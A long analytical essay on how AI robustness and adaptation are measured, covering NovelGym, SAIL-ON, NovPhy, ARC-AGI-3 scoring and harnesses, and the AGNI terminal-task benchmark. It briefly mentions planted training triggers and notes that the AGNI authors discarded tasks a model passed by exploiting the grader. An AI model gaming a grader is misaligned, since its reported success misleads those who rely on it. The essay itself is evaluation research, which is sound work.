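Their case that catastrophic surprises are inevitable is weaker. They rely partly on a theorem that any environment with at least three states and two steps has a distorted picture that makes a disastrous policy look best. This proves that a disastrous mistake is possible, but not that any developers have made one. The history they cite is more persuasive. Researchers discovered that tiny changes to an image could fool a classifier, then that physical objects could, and then that attackers could plant hidden triggers during training. People considered each attack unlikely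 or impractical until somebody demonstrated it.

The slow loop belongs to what Jin and Lee call the community, which includes researchers and companies. They ask people to keep testing systems after release, invite outsiders to attack them, and perhaps set up a public register of AI failures like the one for software vulnerabilities. They also recommend some abilities inside the system, such as backtracking after an error in reasoning, but the paper is not mainly an argument for models that learn during use. A company could follow most of its advice with models whose weights never change between releases.

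Jin and Lee mainly object to waiting for failures, as in the table above, where engineers learn about glass doors only after a robot has failed. They would have engineers look for such failures beforehand, for example by adding glass doors, wet floors and mirrored lifts to a simulated hospital. They warn that new weaknesses can appear faster than any cycle of repairs can fix them.

They present antifragility as a complement to robustness and concede that traditional robustness may be enough in a very stable setting. They recommend running stress tests in simulation or on a small scale, where failures do little harm. They consider it unrealistic to avoid every catastrophic surprise, and say that designing methods that reliably shrink the gap is an open problem. Publishing new weaknesses can also help attackers, so they want rules for disclosure.

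Burton and colleagues, who prefer to adapt the system around the model, suggest that it may be wise at first to limit AI to a few of the system's components or to analysing its recorded data. But they concede that as systems become more complex, resilience will probably require lifelong learning, and perhaps AI in every component.

Whether retraining is enough depends largely on how long a change lasts and how soon somebody needs a response. Glass doors may stay for decades, so it makes sense for porters to carry the meals while engineers retrain the model. If a folder is read-only until lunchtime, the agent has to work with its current model.

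## How robustness, resilience and adaptation are measured

The porters who carried the hospital meals and an agent that saves its file in another folder both complete their tasks, but a success rate alone can't show who or what adapted, how far performance fell first, or how long the recovery took. Researchers measure these separately, and some of the disagreement about whether AI systems can adapt comes from comparing scores that measure different capacities.

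### Accuracy on unfamiliar data

The simplest measure of robustness is a model's accuracy on data from a different distribution. If a model answers *n* such questions and gets *c* of them right, then

accuracy under shift = *c* / *n*

loss = accuracy on familiar data − accuracy under shift

An image classifier that recognises 92% of road signs in daylight and 81% at night loses 11 percentage points of accuracy. It judges each picture separately with fixed weights, so it cannot recover or adapt. The size of the loss therefore depends only on the model's robustness.

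This is no longer true if the classifier updates its weights during the test, or if a language model can read examples in its context. For instance, the accuracy that de Wynter measured depended on both how well the models learned from their examples and how robust the result was, and a single figure can't separate the two.

### Before and after a change

Because an agent attempts its task many times, testers can also track its performance after the initial drop. In *NovelGym*, Goel, Wei and colleagues (2024) built a small grid world, inspired by Minecraft, where an agent gathers materials to make a pogo stick. They train the agent until it reliably succeeds, then change the world and test the agent immediately, and again after it has practised. NovGrid, an earlier toolkit they cite, adds changes to tasks in MiniGrid, another set of grid worlds.

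NovelGym uses five measures. In the table, *S* is the share of episodes (attempts at the task) that succeed, and *t* is the average time per episode.

| Measure | Formula | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Performance before the novelty | *S*(before) | Competence at the familiar task |
| Novelty impact | *S*(before) − *S*(just after) | Robustness, if the value is small |
| Time to adapt | Practice needed to meet a chosen standard again | Agility |
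| Performance after adapting | *S*(after practice) | Adaptiveness, if the agent changed what it does |
| Efficiency after adapting | Δ*t* = *t*(before) − *t*(after practice) | Whether the agent now works faster or slower |

None of these measures depends on which part of a system changes in response to novelty. Goel and colleagues tested agents that learn by trial and error, but testers could also use them for a language model that adapts only by writing itself notes.

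Their results show why one measure isn't enough. Two of the four agents combined planning with trial and error, following a plan until an action failed and then learning how to get back to a situation the planner could handle. The other two had learned the whole task by trial and error and continued training after the change. All four succeeded every time in the original world.

When Goel and colleagues put a fence around the trees, the success rates of the two planning agents fell by about 40 points, and those of the other two agents fell to zero. After practice, all four succeeded in 92% to 96% of attempts. The planning agents needed fewer than 70,000 steps of practice, while the others needed about 700,000 and 850,000.

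Goel and colleagues write that the planning agents adapted faster to every novelty, but their table of results contains an exception. When the crafting table was on fire and the agent had to fetch water, one trial-and-error agent needed about 127,000 steps, roughly half as many as either planning agent.

The printed formula for the efficiency measure makes Δ*t* positive when an agent has become faster. However, the results table marks lower values as better and gives about −3 for agents that had access to a helpful chest of materials, so the subtraction there seems to run in the opposite direction. If so, the planning agents adapted quickly to the fence but ended up with slower routines, since their time per attempt rose by about twice as much as the other agents' did.

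The planning agents also missed the chest, which held everything they needed for the pogo stick. They start learning only when an action fails, and the chest didn't make any action fail, so they carried on as before, much like the agent that kept walking around Balloch's harmless lava. Goel and colleagues measure time partly to detect such missed shortcuts.

### How fast performance returns

If recovery is counted as a share of the lost performance, the measure of resilience that Galaitsi and colleagues propose can be written as

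recovery rate = (*S*(after) − *S*(lowest)) / (*S*(before) − *S*(lowest)) ÷ recovery time

A system whose performance never drops has no recovery rate, because the formula would divide by zero. A system can also have a high rate but recover poorly. If it regains a tenth of its lost performance in six minutes and then stops improving, its rate is 100% per hour. Testers therefore need to report the final level of performance as well as the rate.

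### Monopoly with new rules

The SAIL-ON programme used a measure that compares each agent with a common reference. Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties*, describe how it worked for the board game Monopoly. In each trial, an agent played 100 games against three simple programmed opponents. At some point, the evaluators changed the game, for example by altering the rent for a hotel or the order of the properties on the board, and kept the change for the remaining games. They scored the agent's reaction as

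novelty reaction performance = agent's win rate after the change ÷ reference agent's win rate before the change

The formula compares every team's agent with the same reference agent. But it leaves out the agent's own win rate before the change, so it mainly measures how strong the agent is afterward. If the reference agent wins 25% of its games, an agent that falls from 80% to 50% scores 2.0, while one that improves from 40% to 45% scores only 1.8. The evaluators also recorded each agent's win rate before the change, which makes it possible to tell whether an agent got worse or better.

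The agent that Gopalakrishnan and colleagues built won 76.5% of its games under the ordinary rules. It won 94.4% after one group of novel changes, which suggests that some of them made the game easier for it. A high score after a change therefore doesn't by itself show that the agent adapted.

### Noticing a change and coping with it

SAIL-ON gave agents a separate score for detection:

novelty detection accuracy = trials with a correct detection and no earlier false alarm ÷ all trials

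Without the rule about false alarms, an agent could do well by announcing a change in the first game of every trial, since a change always comes eventually.

An agent can score very differently on detecting a change and on winning afterwards. After hard changes to the position or colour groups of the properties, the Monopoly agent won 81.6% of its games but detected the change in only 32% of trials. After hard changes that added new types of object or action, it detected the change in 48% of trials but won 28.9% of its games.

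The agent's design may explain how it could win without detecting a novelty. It rates each possible move using factors such as rents and dice probabilities, some of which it reads directly from the current state of the game. Its choices can therefore adjust to a new rent even if it never reports a novelty. It is easier to understand how the agent could detect a novelty but fail to cope with it, because detecting a new type of property isn't enough to work out what the property is worth.

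It is also hard to test at once whether an agent can detect a novelty and whether it can perform its task under it. *NovPhy*, a set of tests based on the game Angry Birds, pairs ordinary tasks with changed ones that need a different solution. This makes detection trivial, because an agent can conclude that something has changed as soon as the old solution stops working. A proper test of detection would need separate trials in which the same solution works before and after the change. NovPhy leaves these out because it focuses more on task performance under novelty.

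Detecting a novel situation still matters when an agent can't handle it alone. The hospital robot, for example, stopped at a glass door and called for help. A test that scored only completed deliveries would give it no credit for this.

### What a test of adaptation has to rule out

An agent may succeed in a changed environment because it adapted, because the change didn't affect it, or because somebody told it what to do. It may fail because it can't adapt or because no agent could have succeeded. A test shows whether an agent can adapt only if it rules out the other explanations.

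Testers therefore hide the change so that the agent has to discover it. SAIL-ON also kept its novelties secret from the agents' developers, who could otherwise have programmed the right responses in advance. A success would then have reflected the developers' foresight more than the agent's ability to adapt.

The task must also remain solvable. If an administrator blocks every folder and the agent has no way to restore access, the best it can do is report the problem. Counting this as a failure to adapt would unfairly lower its score.

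Finally, the old strategy has to fail, because otherwise an agent can succeed by carrying on as before. *NovPhy* illustrates this with a bowling game. The player can't avoid a lane that has become slippery, because the ball has to roll across it, but could ignore a new colour on the wall.

NovPhy uses the same idea to decide where to introduce changes. It divides each solution into the immediate effect of the agent's action, what follows from that, and the events that complete the task. Each novelty must affect at least one of these stages. NovPhy also combines eight novelties with five physical situations, such as rolling and falling, to give 40 types of changed task. An agent that copes with a novelty in one situation but not in the others may have found a trick that works only there.

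This is harder to arrange for terminal agents, which can usually do a task in many ways. Singh and colleagues use GPT-5.5 to write each changed environment and a new reference solution. They keep the task only if the new solution passes the grader and the original one fails. GPT-5.5 must then solve the changed task in at least one attempt, and a further check of its successful runs must show that it encountered the change and adapted to it. They also reject tasks that GPT-5.5 passed by exploiting the grader.

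These checks seem to work for other models too. Across the three sets of tasks, agents interacted with the changed part of the environment in at least 90.7% of runs, and they succeeded by bypassing it in at most 2.7%. But the checks also remove any change that GPT-5.5 can't handle, so the tests provide little evidence about harder changes. Because GPT-5.5 is also one of the models tested, the selection may favour it.

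### The adaptation gap

Singh and colleagues compare an agent's success rate on three versions of each task. *P*(base) is its rate in the original environment and *P*(novel) its rate after the hidden change. *P*(disclosed) is its rate when the instruction states the change but gives no advice on how to respond. They define

adaptation gap = *P*(base) − *P*(novel)

disclosure gain = *P*(disclosed) − *P*(novel)

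recovery fraction = disclosure gain ÷ adaptation gap

Suppose an agent succeeds at 80% of the original tasks and 50% of the changed ones, but 71% of the changed ones when told about the change. Its adaptation gap is 30 points, its disclosure gain is 21 points, and its recovery fraction is 70%. Telling the agent about the change restores most of its lost performance, but its success rate remains nine points below the original because it sometimes can't act successfully even with that information.

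The "recovery fraction" compares separate runs, some with extra information. It doesn't measure an agent's recovery over time, so it isn't a measure of resilience, as its name might suggest. It reflects the benefit of planning ahead as well as the benefit of not having to find the problem. An agent that knows about the read-only folder from the start can plan around it, whereas an uninformed agent may have to undo work that relied on the folder. The fraction becomes unreliable when the gap is small. For example, a gap of two points and a gain of three would give a fraction of 150%.

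The agent gets one attempt at the task per run, so the adaptation gap measures how well it adapts within that attempt. An agent that needs 40 attempts to learn a better strategy would do badly on this test, even if it did very well later. In NovelGym, the same agent would have a long adaptation time but a high final score.

### Learning from examples

Some measures have "adaptability" in their name but don't involve a changed environment. One is the adaptability delta:

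adaptability delta = success rate with a few examples − success rate with none

Researchers call a test few-shot if the model first sees a few examples of the task, and zero-shot if it sees none. If a model sorts 60% of customer complaints correctly without examples and 75% after seeing five, the difference, or delta, is 15 percentage points.

The delta between a model's scores with and without examples measures how much it learns from its context when somebody supplies the right material. The model doesn't have to notice that a plan has failed or find out why, so the delta can't replace a test with a hidden change. A model that already sorts 95% of complaints correctly without examples can gain at most five percentage points, so a low delta may mean only that it didn't need the examples. The delta could still be useful for comparing models with similar zero-shot scores.

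### Counting actions in a new game

ARC-AGI-3 also has no before-and-after comparison. Each game is new to the player, who has to explore it, work out the rules and the goal, and then win. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) counts the actions a player needs when first playing a game, because this total includes both exploring and carrying out a plan.

If a typical successful human finishes a level in *h* actions and the AI needs *a*, the AI's score for that level is

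level score = (*h* / *a*)², up to a maximum of 1.15

An AI that uses twice as many actions as the human scores 25%. Without the square it would score 50%, which the paper describes as too generous. The paper's equation applies the square after the limit, which would allow a maximum score of 1.32, but its text gives a maximum of 1.15. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* also gives 1.15, and explains that a move counts as an action only if it affects the game. An AI can reason for an hour before each move without losing points, so the score doesn't measure agility in the sense of a fast response.

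The scoring is based on one used for robots that have to reach a destination. As Lassiter and Bent describe it, success weighted by path length is the average of

(1 if the robot arrives, otherwise 0) × shortest path ÷ the longer of the shortest path and the path taken

A robot that travels 20 metres when 10 would do gets half a point. This scoring method wouldn't suit ARC-AGI-3, because a player who doesn't know the rules can't be expected to find the shortest solution at once. Comparing the AI with people who are also new to the game allows for some exploration.

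Later levels count for more, because they are harder and a player might pass the first one by luck. In a game with *n* levels, level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2, and so on:

game score = (1 × *s*₁ + 2 × *s*₂ + … + *n* × *sₙ*) / (1 + 2 + … + *n*)

Here *s*₁ is the score for level 1, and unfinished levels score zero. The game score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels that the AI has completed. The total score is the average of all the game scores.

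Suppose the human figure is 10 actions on each of five levels. An AI takes 10, 20, 8 and 40 actions on the first four levels and never finishes the fifth. Its level scores are 1, 0.25, 1.15, 0.0625 and 0. The third would be 1.56 without the limit. The weighted sum is 1 + 0.5 + 3.45 + 0.25 + 0 = 5.2, and dividing by 15 gives 34.7%. Even with perfect play on the first four levels, it could have scored at most 10/15, or 66.7%.

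### Changing the human standard

The value of *h* depends on which human is used as the standard. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the original standard was the second-best of ten first-time players, chosen to exclude a single outstanding performance. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports two problems with this standard. In at least one level, an early choice players had to make blindly could rule out the shortest solution, so luck had too much influence. Because no level could score more than 100%, a player who easily beat the standard on every level but one would still finish below 100%.

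ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) dates the revised rules to 14 April 2026. The standard for each level changed from the second-best player to the median player, and the maximum level score rose from 1.0 to 1.15. ARC Prize says that these changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point, but the effect on a single level can be much larger. If the second-best player needed 20 actions and the median player 30, an AI that needs 40 would score 56% under the new rules, up from 25% under the old ones.

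The median includes only people who finished the level. When an even number of people finish, ARC Prize takes the slower of the middle two. In one public game, only two of twelve players completed every level, so the slower of the two sets the standard for the last level. A score of 100% therefore means that the AI finished every level about as efficiently as a typical person who succeeded, rather than the average person who tried, since many people gave up or got stuck.

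momom2, in *momom2's Shortform*, accuses the benchmark's designers of choosing rules that guarantee high human scores, punish anything below human level and hide anything above it. The result, in this view, is close to a yes-or-no verdict on whether an AI matches people. This is partly fair. An AI that needs three times as many actions as the human gets only 11% for a level, and the limit of 1.15 conceals most of any advantage over people. To show that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than people on most levels, ARC Prize had to publish a separate comparison. But the score still distinguishes an AI that needs twice as many actions from one that needs three times as many, so it isn't just a verdict.

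Another rule may lower weaker systems' scores more than the benchmark's designers suggest. To limit expense, they stop an AI once it has taken five times as many actions on a level as a human. They consider the effect negligible because a level finished that slowly would score at most 4%. But players must complete the levels in order, so an AI stopped on level 2 also loses the chance to score on later levels, which carry more weight.

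ARC-AGI-3 scores also depend on the harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserves its reasoning between requests. A score therefore measures how efficiently a model and its harness together learn an unfamiliar game. It doesn't measure how much performance they would lose, or how they would recover, if the rules changed after they had learned the game.

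### Two agents, one change

In this invented example, the ranking of two agents depends on the measure used. Agent A succeeds in 95% of episodes before a change and 70% from then on. Agent B succeeds in 80% before the change and 20% just after it, then improves at a constant rate to 75% over 40 episodes and stays there.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B | Which looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate loss | 25 points | 60 points | A |
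| Final success rate | 70% | 75% | B |
| Share of the loss regained per episode, over 40 episodes | 0% | 2.3% | B |
| Gap between original and final success | 25 points | 5 points | B |
| SAIL-ON's ratio over the first 100 episodes, if the reference agent succeeds 50% of the time | 1.40 | 1.28 | A |

The time to adapt depends on the standard the testers set. If they only require performance to stop changing, A appears to adapt immediately, although it never improved. If they require 72%, B gets there after nearly 40 episodes and A never does. Disclosure gain can't be calculated from the log, because nobody told either agent about the change.

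Someone who wants the most work done could compare total successes. B averages 47.5% while it is improving, so it succeeds about 19 times in the first 40 episodes, against 28 for A. After that, B gains 0.05 successes per episode on A. It needs 9 ÷ 0.05 = 180 more episodes to catch up, so A leads until episode 220. A 100-game SAIL-ON trial would always end before then.

Comparing each agent with its own past performance gives a different result. A falls short of its old rate by 0.25 successes per episode. B loses about 13 successes in the first 40 episodes, but only 0.05 per episode after that. After episode 55, B has lost fewer successes than A. A company choosing an agent would probably care more about total successes, while a researcher studying adaptation would care how each agent changed.

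Therefore, no single number can rank systems on robustness, resilience, adaptiveness and agility. B adapted far better than A, but A is the better choice for a user whose environment changes every 50 episodes, provided that it loses no more each time.

A small loss can also be misleading if a system had little to lose. Suppose Agent C falls from 15% to 10%. Its gap of five points is as small as B's final gap, but C now fails nine times out of ten. Dividing the gap by the original success rate helps, and Singh and colleagues do this when they select tasks of varying difficulty. By this measure, C has lost 33% of its original performance, compared with 26% for A and 6% for B. But dividing doesn't help with a model that guesses the answers to yes-or-no questions. It scores about 50% before and after almost any change, so its loss is close to zero by either calculation.

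## Whether models can learn unfamiliar environments

ARC-AGI-3 is the main test of whether a model can learn new rules at run time. It consists entirely of exploratory problems, the kind that models found hardest on CL-bench. In March 2026, the leading models could hardly play its games. By September, one of them had an almost perfect score, although people disagree about how much of that score was due to its harness.

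### A game without instructions

One of the games, ls20, shows a map on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025), the player has to bring a symbol to a matching object, and the symbol must go through various transformations on the way. An AI receives each picture as text, together with the number of the current level and the available actions, which are at most five keys, an undo and a click on a cell. It is told only that it is playing a game and should win, so it has to find out what the keys do, which objects matter and what counts as winning.

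ARC Prize set up its own game studio and built 135 of these environments. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the designers could rely on basic ideas such as solid objects, symmetry and gravity, but not on letters, numbers or conventions such as green for "go". Each game needed several mechanics and at least six levels, the first an easy tutorial. It also had to differ from existing video games and from the rest of the set. The team considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate programs combined.

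The team also wanted to rule out success by luck, a weakness of an earlier preview. In a 2025 competition on the preview games, the winning agent was a small network that learned which actions changed the picture and tried those first. It scored 12.58% and took about 256,000 actions. For the final version, the designers required that a random player win a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts. They exempted tutorials, and a random player beats the first level of ls20 about once in 355 attempts.

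ARC Prize published 25 of the games as a demonstration and kept 110 private. The private games are harder and mostly use different mechanics. Half of them form the "semi-private" set used to test commercial models. Testers have to send this set to the developers' servers, so there is a small risk that the games leak.

To make sure that people could learn the games, ARC Prize tested more than 450 members of the public in San Francisco. They got the same information as the models and one attempt at each game. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two finished every level. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the environments means only that every game met this standard. In the results ARC Prize published for the public games, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried a game called r11l finished it, but only two out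 of fourteen finished bp35.

### Six months of scores

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score of any frontier model, at 0.50%. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports that Opus 4.8 later reached 1.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%. Claude Opus 5 then scored 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. All these scores are on hidden games with ARC Prize's standard harness.

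Alberto writes that humans reliably score above 90%, but this is hard to reconcile with the completion rates, because people who get stuck score well below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low figure, but 48% falls within the rough range of 40% to 80% estimated by momom2, an independent critic of the benchmark. Astra, which scored 62.7% on harder games, may therefore already do better than the average person who tries them.

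### Why earlier models failed

ARC Prize examined 160 replays by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 to find out what went wrong when they scored 0.43% and 0.18%, respectively, on ARC-AGI-3 (*Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*). Staff wrote a correct strategy for each game, had coding agents compare it with the models' reasoning, and checked the findings by hand.

The most common problem was that a model identified what an action did but not how it fitted into the game. In cd82, the player has to turn a container the right way and then dip it in paint to copy a target picture. By its fourth step, Opus had identified the key that rotated the container, and by its sixth it had seen another key apply the paint. It never combined these facts into a plan, and it scored zero.

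Models also mistook the games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated ls20 as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks. Remembering other games can be useful, but the model based its whole theory of how ls20 worked on a slight visual resemblance and wasted its moves testing that theory. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth had similarly found that, even in much simpler tasks, models struggled to overcome preferences from their training.

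Even winning a level could hurt a model's later play. Opus finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The level was easy enough that the mistake didn't matter. The second level required the player to match shapes and push them, but Opus decided to click on each target to fill it and never recovered. A tester who counted only completed levels would have taken the first one as evidence that Opus understood the game.

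Opus tended to settle on a wrong theory too early, while GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea without committing to it. In ar25, a game about reflections, GPT-5.5 named the mirror effect but kept returning to comparisons with Tetris, Frogger and Pong. GPT-5.5's reasoning came from a special mode that prompts for more explanation, so it may not match the official runs exactly.

OpenAI looked at similar behaviour in GPT-5.6 Sol and attributed much of it to the harness. After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only its visible replies and the record of play. Once this record passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part. Each picture has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold at most about 42 pictures, while a game can take hundreds of moves. This would help explain why a model might keep reconsidering what kind of game it is playing, since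 it can't see its earlier conclusions.

OpenAI then turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off the beginning. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and its output fell to about a sixth of what it had been. OpenAI tested a later model than the ones ARC Prize analysed, so the result doesn't prove that the harness caused the earlier models' mistakes. Opus's trouble with the paint began within six steps, so the limit on old moves can't explain it, though the loss of its reasoning might.

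### What Astra wrote down

Astra did far better than its predecessors even with the standard harness, which lets a model choose what notes to carry forward. It used these notes to build a compact description of each game. In the game s5i5, for example, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a plan to extend the colour 8 mechanism to length 3, retract the colour 10 mechanism to length 2, then shorten the colour 8 mechanism to length 1. Another note listed where to click for each operation. In a different game, Astra recorded the turn number, the player's position, the direction it was facing and whether it was carrying anything.

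ARC Prize had seen other models do this, but found Astra's notes unusually precise and dense. Opus 5 had also translated games into algebra and written equations for reflections.

Notes like these seem well suited to the problems that made earlier models fail. A plan that lists its steps in order connects each action to a purpose, and a short rule can remain in the notes after the reasoning behind it is gone. However, the evidence comes from replays, and ARC Prize reports no comparison in which Astra played without its notes. A model that understands a game will probably write good notes about it, so the notes could be a result of Astra's understanding as much as a cause.

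In another test, Astra used a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. One of the games, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. Astra first wrote a program to find its way, then added one for combat and another to predict the patrols. It also wrote a program that compared its predictions with what happened. A similar check might have helped Opus avoid its mistaken theory about teleporting. The people in ARC Prize's study had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats these results as the performance of the model and its tools together.

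### The 99.9% score

Astra achieved its best-known result with the Provider Adapter harness. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, this harness preserves a model's reasoning state and compacts longer conversations, the two changes OpenAI had recommended in July. ARC Prize ran Astra with both harnesses at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it answers.

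| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

More thinking usually helped a great deal with the standard harness but made hardly any difference with the other one. If "none" in the last row means that private reasoning was turned off altogether, the other harness had little reasoning to preserve, so most of the 61.5-point gain must have come from how it handled the rest of the conversation. Remembering what happened earlier in a game may therefore matter more than thinking hard about each move.

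Constantin (2026) attributes Astra's score to the harness in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. The harness accounts for the difference between 62.7% and 99.9%, but it can't account for the whole score, because GPT-5.6 Sol had the same two features and reached only 38.3% on easier games.

ARC Prize originally had good reason to refuse to use special harnesses for official scores, because a harness can help with some games and be useless for others. Researchers at Duke University built one after seeing three of the public games. With it, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of tr87, but still scored 0% on bp35. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* also lists a harness that contains as much human knowledge as possible and scores 95.3% on the public games, which reflects the knowledge of the people who wrote it.

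momom2 thought that refusing all harnesses was a mistake, comparable to banning step-by-step reasoning from the first ARC benchmark. François Chollet, who designed the benchmarks, now draws the line elsewhere. The Decoder reports that he accepts general settings that nobody developed for ARC-AGI-3 and that every customer can use. He admits that this may make comparisons between companies less equal, but finds it acceptable if ARC Prize reports the settings and costs clearly. The leaderboard now shows both kinds of result.

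Under this rule, the Provider Adapter harness seems like a fair way to test adaptation because it contains no strategies for the games and doesn't choose any moves. Astra had to discover the rules, and the harness kept those discoveries available to it. The model's weights stayed fixed while its context changed, so the combined system adapted, but the model made the discoveries. People also remember their earlier thoughts while they play, so in this respect the harness makes the test more like the human one.

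The standard harness is still useful because it treats every company's models alike. ARC Prize also believes that a future human-level AI should be able to solve the games with this harness alone. The Provider Adapter preserves reasoning that ARC Prize cannot see, which makes it harder to study how a model learned a game.

With the Provider Adapter harness and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model works out the mechanics, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected AI systems to need much more exploration than people even when they eventually won. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that deployed models learn essentially nothing, because Astra had no instructions and brute-force search would have taken many more actions.

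### Training on similar games

The hidden test set makes it unlikely that Astra or Opus 5 had memorised the games. But a developer could still generate thousands of similar puzzles and train a model on them. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that something like this happened, intentionally or not, with the two earlier ARC benchmarks. When Google's Gemini 3 worked on a puzzle from one of those benchmarks, it correctly called the number 3 green, although its prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colour code.

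The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public and hasn't explained the model's large gain. Anthropic could likewise have rewarded the model for exploring, finding rules and correcting itself in comparable games, but there is no proof that it did.

Some independent evidence comes from Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on it, about the same as Fable 5 and Kimi K3, and improved on Opus 4.8 by far less than it did on ARC-AGI-3. In one puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. It had received no feedback yet, so it must have recognised the type of puzzle from the opening picture. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning says this pattern is consistent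 with the model having been trained on the genre.

Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that one bad result on an unusual game could be an isolated case. Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on a few ARC-AGI-3 games, despite being much weaker overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved more broadly on Witness, but by much less.

If the model trained on similar puzzles, its scores would still be meaningful. Like a person who plays many puzzle games, it would have learned how to approach a new one, but it would still have to find out what the keys do. But the scores would overstate how well it learns other kinds of environments. The same doubt applies to Astra, which came out later still. Better evidence would come from tasks whose format no developer has seen, ideally a range of them, since results on a single new puzzle would be weak evidence either way.

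### How far the puzzles stand for open situations

ARC-AGI-3 also makes learning easier than many real environments do. Nothing changes until the player acts, so a model can think for any length of time before each move. The same action in the same state always has the same effect, so one careful experiment can answer a question. There are only a few kinds of action, some games let the player undo a move, and the player can see when a level is complete. Every game has a solution that at least two people have found.

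An agent working on a company's computers can choose from thousands of commands, and other people may change its files while it works. Some of its mistakes will be permanent. It may not find out for weeks whether it did what its users wanted, and some of its tasks may be impossible.

ARC Prize accepts that its games are narrow in scope and don't represent the complexity of the real world. It considers Astra's results meaningful progress towards generalisation but doesn't claim that the model is AGI, meaning an AI that can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. It had warned at the launch that a perfect score would not prove that a model is AGI.

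Another difference is that players start a new ARC-AGI-3 game without a routine that has worked before, so they know they have to explore. The agent that saves its files in /workspace has a plan that normally works and no warning that anything has changed. Later levels of the games are a little closer to this situation when they add new mechanics. Opus did badly when this happened in ka59 because it trusted the theory it had just used to win a level.

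## Whether agents revise a plan when the environment changes

An agent whose routine normally works has little reason to explore before it starts. In September 2026, Singh and colleagues published a test of how such an agent copes when a hidden change breaks the routine.

### Finding an assumption to break

Their pipeline is called AGNI, short for Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection. GPT-5.5 first attempts a terminal task eight times, and AGNI drops the task if every attempt fails. GPT-5.5 then compares the runs with a reference solution and lists the assumptions that the instruction doesn't guarantee. These can concern:

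- what the agent expects to see, such as a file in a certain place
- how it can act, such as which commands the computer has
- what it may do, such as where it can write
- how the computer responds, such as what a command does by default

For each relevant kind of assumption, GPT-5.5 proposes five changes that would make an assumption of that kind false. AGNI discards duplicate and weak proposals, then GPT-5.5 builds the remaining changes.

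One task is to start a server in the background and register a model with it. The successful runs used `nohup`, a command that keeps a program running after the user logs out. AGNI placed a script in front of `nohup` that blocks it from launching the server, but an agent can still start the server directly. GPT-5.5 then made eight attempts at the changed task to show that it could still be solved.

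GPT-5.4-mini passed this task in one run and failed it in another. In the successful run, it read the launch log, identified `nohup` as the obstacle, started the server without it and checked that the server responded. In the failed run, it kept trying commands that used `nohup` and never got the server working. A single run per task would therefore be weak evidence about a model.

### What the models lost

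Singh and colleagues ran each of seven models five times on every task, with up to 32 turns per run. The tasks came from three collections: Endless Terminals, TB-Lite and Terminal-Bench 2 (TB-2). The table gives the average success rates of the seven models.

| Task set | Pairs of tasks | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endless Terminals | 140 | 84.1% | 53.4% | 30.7 |
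| TB-Lite | 118 | 63.6% | 37.6% | 26.0 |
| TB-2 | 87 | 56.2% | 39.8% | 16.5 |

Every model did worse on the changed tasks in all three sets, but the size of the average loss depends partly on how the changes were selected. GPT-5.5 was instructed to propose changes that would lower the success rate of a weaker or less careful agent, and AGNI kept only those that made the original solution fail. Singh and colleagues then picked the final pairs to cover a range of difficulty, judged partly by how much worse two smaller models did after each change. A different mix of pairs would have given a different average, so these figures don't predict how much a deployed agent's performance will drop when something changes on its computer.

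The differences between models are more informative because all seven faced the same changes, but even these differences depend on the measure. The last column below shows each model's drop in success rate on TB-2 divided by its original rate.

| Model | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Loss in points | Share of original success lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 88.8% | 79.7% | 9.1 | 10% |
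| GPT-5.4-mini | 75.9% | 46.6% | 29.3 | 39% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 73.8% | 61.4% | 12.4 | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66.0% | 54.0% | 12.0 | 18% |
| Grok-4.20 | 40.0% | 16.6% | 23.4 | 59% |
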